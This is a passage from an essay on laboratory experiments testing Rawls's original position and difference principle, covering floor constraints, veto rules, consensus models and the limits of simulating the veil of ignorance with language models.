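The stakes were also small and the sessions short. Most groups still treated the payoffs as incomes in a society, but one participant said the group was deciding for itself and that the researchers "can do the generalizations afterward". Frohlich and Oppenheimer concede that a conflict between the actual money and what it represents may be built into the method. Raising the stakes might worsen this conflict by giving people more reason to think about the money instead of the imagined society.

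### Does a choice make a principle just?

Even a perfect prediction of what people would choose does not explain why anyone should obey the result. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Someone who would have sold a painting cheaply before learning its value has no duty to sell it at that price afterwards.

Reviewing Rawls's *Political Liberalism* in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Bernard Williams agrees that a hypothetical choice does not bind a self-interested person. But he thinks critics who press this point misunderstand Rawls, because anyone willing to imagine being in the original position already wants to live with others on fair terms and uses the exercise to work out what those terms are.

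Agreements in the laboratory are real, but they bind at most the five people who made them, and only for that session's payments, so they don't answer Dworkin's objection for anyone else. Other people need a different reason to care about the result, and the natural one is Williams's, that the choice helps to show what fairness requires. That reason depends on moral assumptions the experiments don't test, such as that nobody should get better terms because they are rich or talented.

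Frohlich and Oppenheimer acknowledge assuming, as "an article of faith" or a working hypothesis, that the right people under the right conditions could hold the same beliefs about justice. They also follow the philosopher of science Karl Popper in treating their conclusions as conjectures that later tests may refute. Experiments can refute the conjecture that most groups behind a veil will choose a floor constraint, but not the claim that whatever such groups choose is just, because no pattern of votes would contradict that claim.

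Some defences of the difference principle don't rely on predicting a choice. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, looks for a way to justify the principle to each person. Votes for the floor constraint don't answer such an argument. The experiments count more strongly against claims about what people could accept. If a broad range of people reasoned impartially and kept rejecting the difference principle, its defenders would have to explain why.

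### Rawls's later view of a guaranteed minimum

Rawls came to think that maximin was not enough to justify the difference principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* explains that he later compared the principle with "restricted utility", which guarantees basic liberties, fair opportunities and an adequate minimum, and then maximises average utility. These guarantees make even the worst position bearable, so maximin gives the parties no reason to reject restricted utility.

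Rawls therefore relied more on reciprocity, the idea that the better-off should not gain at the expense of the worse-off. In the sample problem from Frohlich and Oppenheimer's booklet, moving from distribution 4 to distribution 3 raises the highest income from $21,000 to $31,000 but lowers the lowest from $15,000 to $14,000. A floor constraint of $14,000 allows the move because nobody falls below the floor, but the difference principle forbids it because the worst-off get less.

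*Mixed conceptions of justice* (2014) quotes Rawls's preface to the 1999 edition of *A Theory of Justice*, where he says he should have divided his argument into two comparisons. The parties would first compare his two principles with average utility alone. They would then compare his principles with a conception that kept equal liberties and fair opportunity but replaced the difference principle with average utility.

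Frohlich and Oppenheimer's participants took democratic liberties for granted, so their task was closer to the second comparison. Rawls had acknowledged in 1971 that mixed conceptions were "much more difficult to argue against" than the principle of utility. The experiments therefore tested the difference principle where he thought his case was weaker.

In his introduction to the paperback edition of *Political Liberalism*, Rawls still called his own conception the most reasonable but accepted that others were reasonable too. His example, quoted in the Darwinian Conservatism blog post *Experimental Testing of the Rawlsian Difference Principle* (2014), replaces the difference principle with the aim of raising social well-being while ensuring that everyone has enough "all-purpose means". This is very close to a floor constraint.

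The blog post presents this as a concession to the experimental results, but gives no evidence that Rawls was responding to them. More than a decade before Frohlich and Oppenheimer published their first results, he had already recognised that mixed conceptions are hard to argue against.

Calling a conception reasonable is also different from calling it just. Estlund (1996) argues in *The Survival of Egalitarian Justice in John Rawls's Political Liberalism* that Rawls's book is mainly about legitimacy, meaning roughly when a state may coerce people. On Estlund's reading, a state that secures the basic liberties can be legitimate even if it rejects the difference principle, but Rawls still thinks that justice requires the principle. If we read the paperback introduction this way, Rawls was allowing that a state could legitimately adopt a guaranteed minimum, without saying that this would be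 as just as adopting the difference principle.

### Why predictions and results differ

When participants don't choose what a theorist predicted, the theorist may have misjudged people, or the experimenter may have departed from the stated conditions. The conditions may also have left the choice open, so that nobody could have predicted it from them alone.

All of these could help explain why groups rejected maximin. Frohlich and Oppenheimer favour the explanation that Rawls misjudged people, who care about need, earnings and incentives as well as the worst outcome. But the experiments also departed from Rawls's conditions, and not only because the stakes were low. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that by the "least advantaged" Rawls meant people who do their share of the work but earn the least, such as unskilled workers. He left the care of people with serious disabilities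 to other principles. Some participants wanted a floor for people who could not work, so they were partly answering a different question from the one Rawls posed.

The conditions may also have left the answer open. *On Measuring Welfare ‘Behind a Veil of Ignorance’* proves that the result can depend on what each member of society may veto. If anyone can veto the acceptance of a distribution, maximin follows. If anyone can instead veto its rejection, society should maximise the geometric mean,

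$$G=x_1^{p_1}\times x_2^{p_2}\times\dots\times x_n^{p_n}$$

where *x*ᵢ is the income of class *i* and *p*ᵢ is its share of the population. One way to understand this is that the most cautious member decides when anyone can block acceptance, and the boldest decides when anyone can block rejection.

With the population shares from the booklet, the geometric mean is about $19,720 for distribution 1 and $17,960 for distribution 4. Choosing the highest geometric mean therefore selects distribution 1, while maximin selects distribution 4. Rawls's unanimity requirement seems to let each person veto a proposal, but it leaves open what happens if people block every proposal.

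To find out why people reject maximin, an experimenter could keep the same four principles and change one condition at a time. If support for maximin grew as the worst payoff became harder to bear, the low stakes would explain much of the earlier result. If support stayed low when participants knew no odds and had several months' income at stake, Rawls probably misjudged people. If support depended heavily on the voting rule, his description of the original position probably left open which principle people would choose. But researchers can't threaten anyone with ruin, so they could never fully test his claim about intolerable outcomes.

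The floor levels varied for a different mix of reasons. Rawls was wrong to doubt that people could agree on a figure, since most groups did, but his conditions don't determine which figure they should choose. The experimenters also asked for the figure earlier than Rawls would have, because participants had to choose it together with the principle. In Rawls's four-stage sequence, people choose principles, then a constitution, then laws, and finally apply those laws to particular cases, with the veil lifting a little at each stage. When lawmakers work out economic policy in detail, they know their society's resources and economy but still don't know their own positions.

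An experimenter could separate the two tasks by letting groups choose a principle first and then giving them facts about average income and the cost of living. If the groups then set similar floors, they had mostly been missing information, but if the floors still varied, the groups probably had different values.

Changing the options participants choose from can also change the result without showing that a theorist was wrong about people. For example, Huang and colleagues asked about dilemmas instead of principles of income distribution and found more support for the greater good. Rawls's argument is relative to his list of principles, so an experiment with different options departs from his conditions. Yet his description of the parties does not explain why the list should contain only those principles.

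Experimenters could test whether adding an option changes how people rank the others by asking the same people to rank two principles, then adding a third. Suppose someone prefers maximising the floor to maximising the average, then ranks a new option first: maximising the average subject to a floor constraint. If they still prefer maximising the floor to maximising the average, the shorter menu only left out their favourite. If their ranking of those two reverses, they may have had no settled ranking for an experiment to discover.

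### Disagreement that remains behind the veil

Muldoon, Lisciandra and colleagues (2014) argue in *Disagreement behind the veil of ignorance* that the veil removes disagreements due to self-interest but not deeper moral ones. For example, people may still disagree about whether need matters more than effort. The veil also changes the structure of these disagreements, and Muldoon and colleagues suggest that models of consensus can help resolve them.

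In a standard consensus model, each person repeatedly revises their opinion by averaging it with other people's, giving more weight to those whose judgement they respect. If *x*ⱼ(*t*) is person *j*'s opinion after round *t*, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight that person *i* gives it, then

$$x_i(t+1)=\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t),\qquad \sum_j w_{ij}=1$$

Suppose three people propose floors of $6,000, $10,000 and $14,000. Each gives a weight of one half to their own opinion and one quarter to each of the others. Their proposals change as follows:

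| Round | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $6,000 | $10,000 | $14,000 |
| 1 | $9,000 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| 2 | $9,750 | $10,000 | $10,250 |

They are approaching $10,000. If all three had given half the weight to person 1 and a quarter to each of the others, they would have settled on $9,000 immediately. The model can therefore explain why people within a group agree on a floor while different groups choose different ones, since the figure depends on who is in the group and whom they respect. Frohlich and Oppenheimer similarly speculate that the floor may be little more than the average, or perhaps the median, of the members' values. Researchers could test this by asking each member privately for a figure before the discussion.

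Rawls can answer that his parties don't even know their own values, so the thick veil hides deeper disagreements too. But they still need some basis for choosing, and Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote the philosopher Stephen Darwall's warning that if we distance ourselves too far from what we care about, we have "no basis for choice".

Rawls's solution was to assume that everyone wants primary goods. Frohlich and Oppenheimer point out that this leaves open how much wealth is worth giving up for more power. Kis (2002), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, adds that the veil requires primary goods to be neutral but can't ensure that they are. If they suit some ways of life better than others, assuming that everyone wants them favours the people who live in those ways.

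### What a simulation must specify

A philosopher who imagines the original position and a programmer who simulates it face the same problem. Either has to decide what the choosers know and want, what they can choose, how they reach agreement and who they are. Changing any of these can change the result:

| What to specify | Example of a change | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Odds | Make the five income classes in the sample problem equally likely | Someone with a risk-aversion coefficient of 1 switches from distribution 1 to distribution 3 |
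| Motives | Let people care about the lowest payoff as well as their own | They may choose equality without being averse to risk |
| Menu | Remove the floor constraint | Its supporters have to choose another principle |
| Discussion and agreement | Let members veto rejection instead of acceptance | Distribution 1 wins instead of distribution 4 |
| Choosers | Use different language models | Groups may maximise the floor more often, as the Chinese models did |

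If someone simply asks a language model what people in the original position would choose, the model has to fill in all of this itself, and the user may not notice. Hare's complaint about Rawls then applies to the model, with patterns in its training text replacing a philosopher's intuitions. The answer may be sensible, but nobody can tell which assumptions produced it.

A more informative simulation would state its assumptions and vary them. Two settings each for the odds, motives, menu of principles and agreement rule, run on three different models, would make 48 combinations. If the floor constraint won in 45 of them, the result would depend little on the programmer's choices, but if it won in only 25, reporting a single run would be misleading. Even if it won in all 48, that would not establish that the principle is just, since the models might all have learned the same answer.

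These details matter more if an organisation uses a simulated agreement to justify a real policy. Gabriel applies Rawls's condition of publicity to AI that helps run important institutions. Under this condition, people should be able to know which principles govern such systems and to accept them despite differing moral beliefs. If a welfare agency defended its software by citing a simulated original position, it would therefore need to explain how it set up the simulation. Citizens could then object that the agency had left out an option or assumed that people care only about money.

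### Are real representatives necessary?

Frohlich and Oppenheimer think it may be impossible for any single person to predict what people with different lives would agree to. Real participants bring their own values and can explain what they would give up. If a broad sample of humanity reached the same agreement, Frohlich and Oppenheimer would treat this as strong evidence of what is just. If different samples chose different principles, they would consider whether justice depends partly on the values of the people concerned.

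Frohlich and Oppenheimer's own experience partly supports their view. They designed the experiments and still guessed wrongly that groups would combine an income floor with a range constraint, which only three groups did. But Howe and Roemer predicted an income floor from a mathematical model without asking anyone. Frohlich and Oppenheimer think that prediction was right for the wrong reason. If so, theorists can sometimes predict the result of a discussion but may need real people to find out why it happened.

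It is less clear that the participants need to meet, since the floor constraint was already the most popular choice before the discussions. A survey could have shown that preference, but not where each group would set the floor or who would give way.

Real representatives may defend their own values as stubbornly as any philosopher, and they can't include everyone a principle affects. Young children and future generations, for example, can't join the discussion, so someone has to imagine what they would accept. A simulation could help by suggesting interests the participants had overlooked.

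A simulation can't give people the experience of taking part. In the sessions with paid work, choosing a principle may have made people work harder, although the evidence is weak. If it did, even a perfectly accurate simulation would be a poor substitute for asking people. They might accept a principle they had helped choose but resent the same principle if a computer had only predicted their choice.
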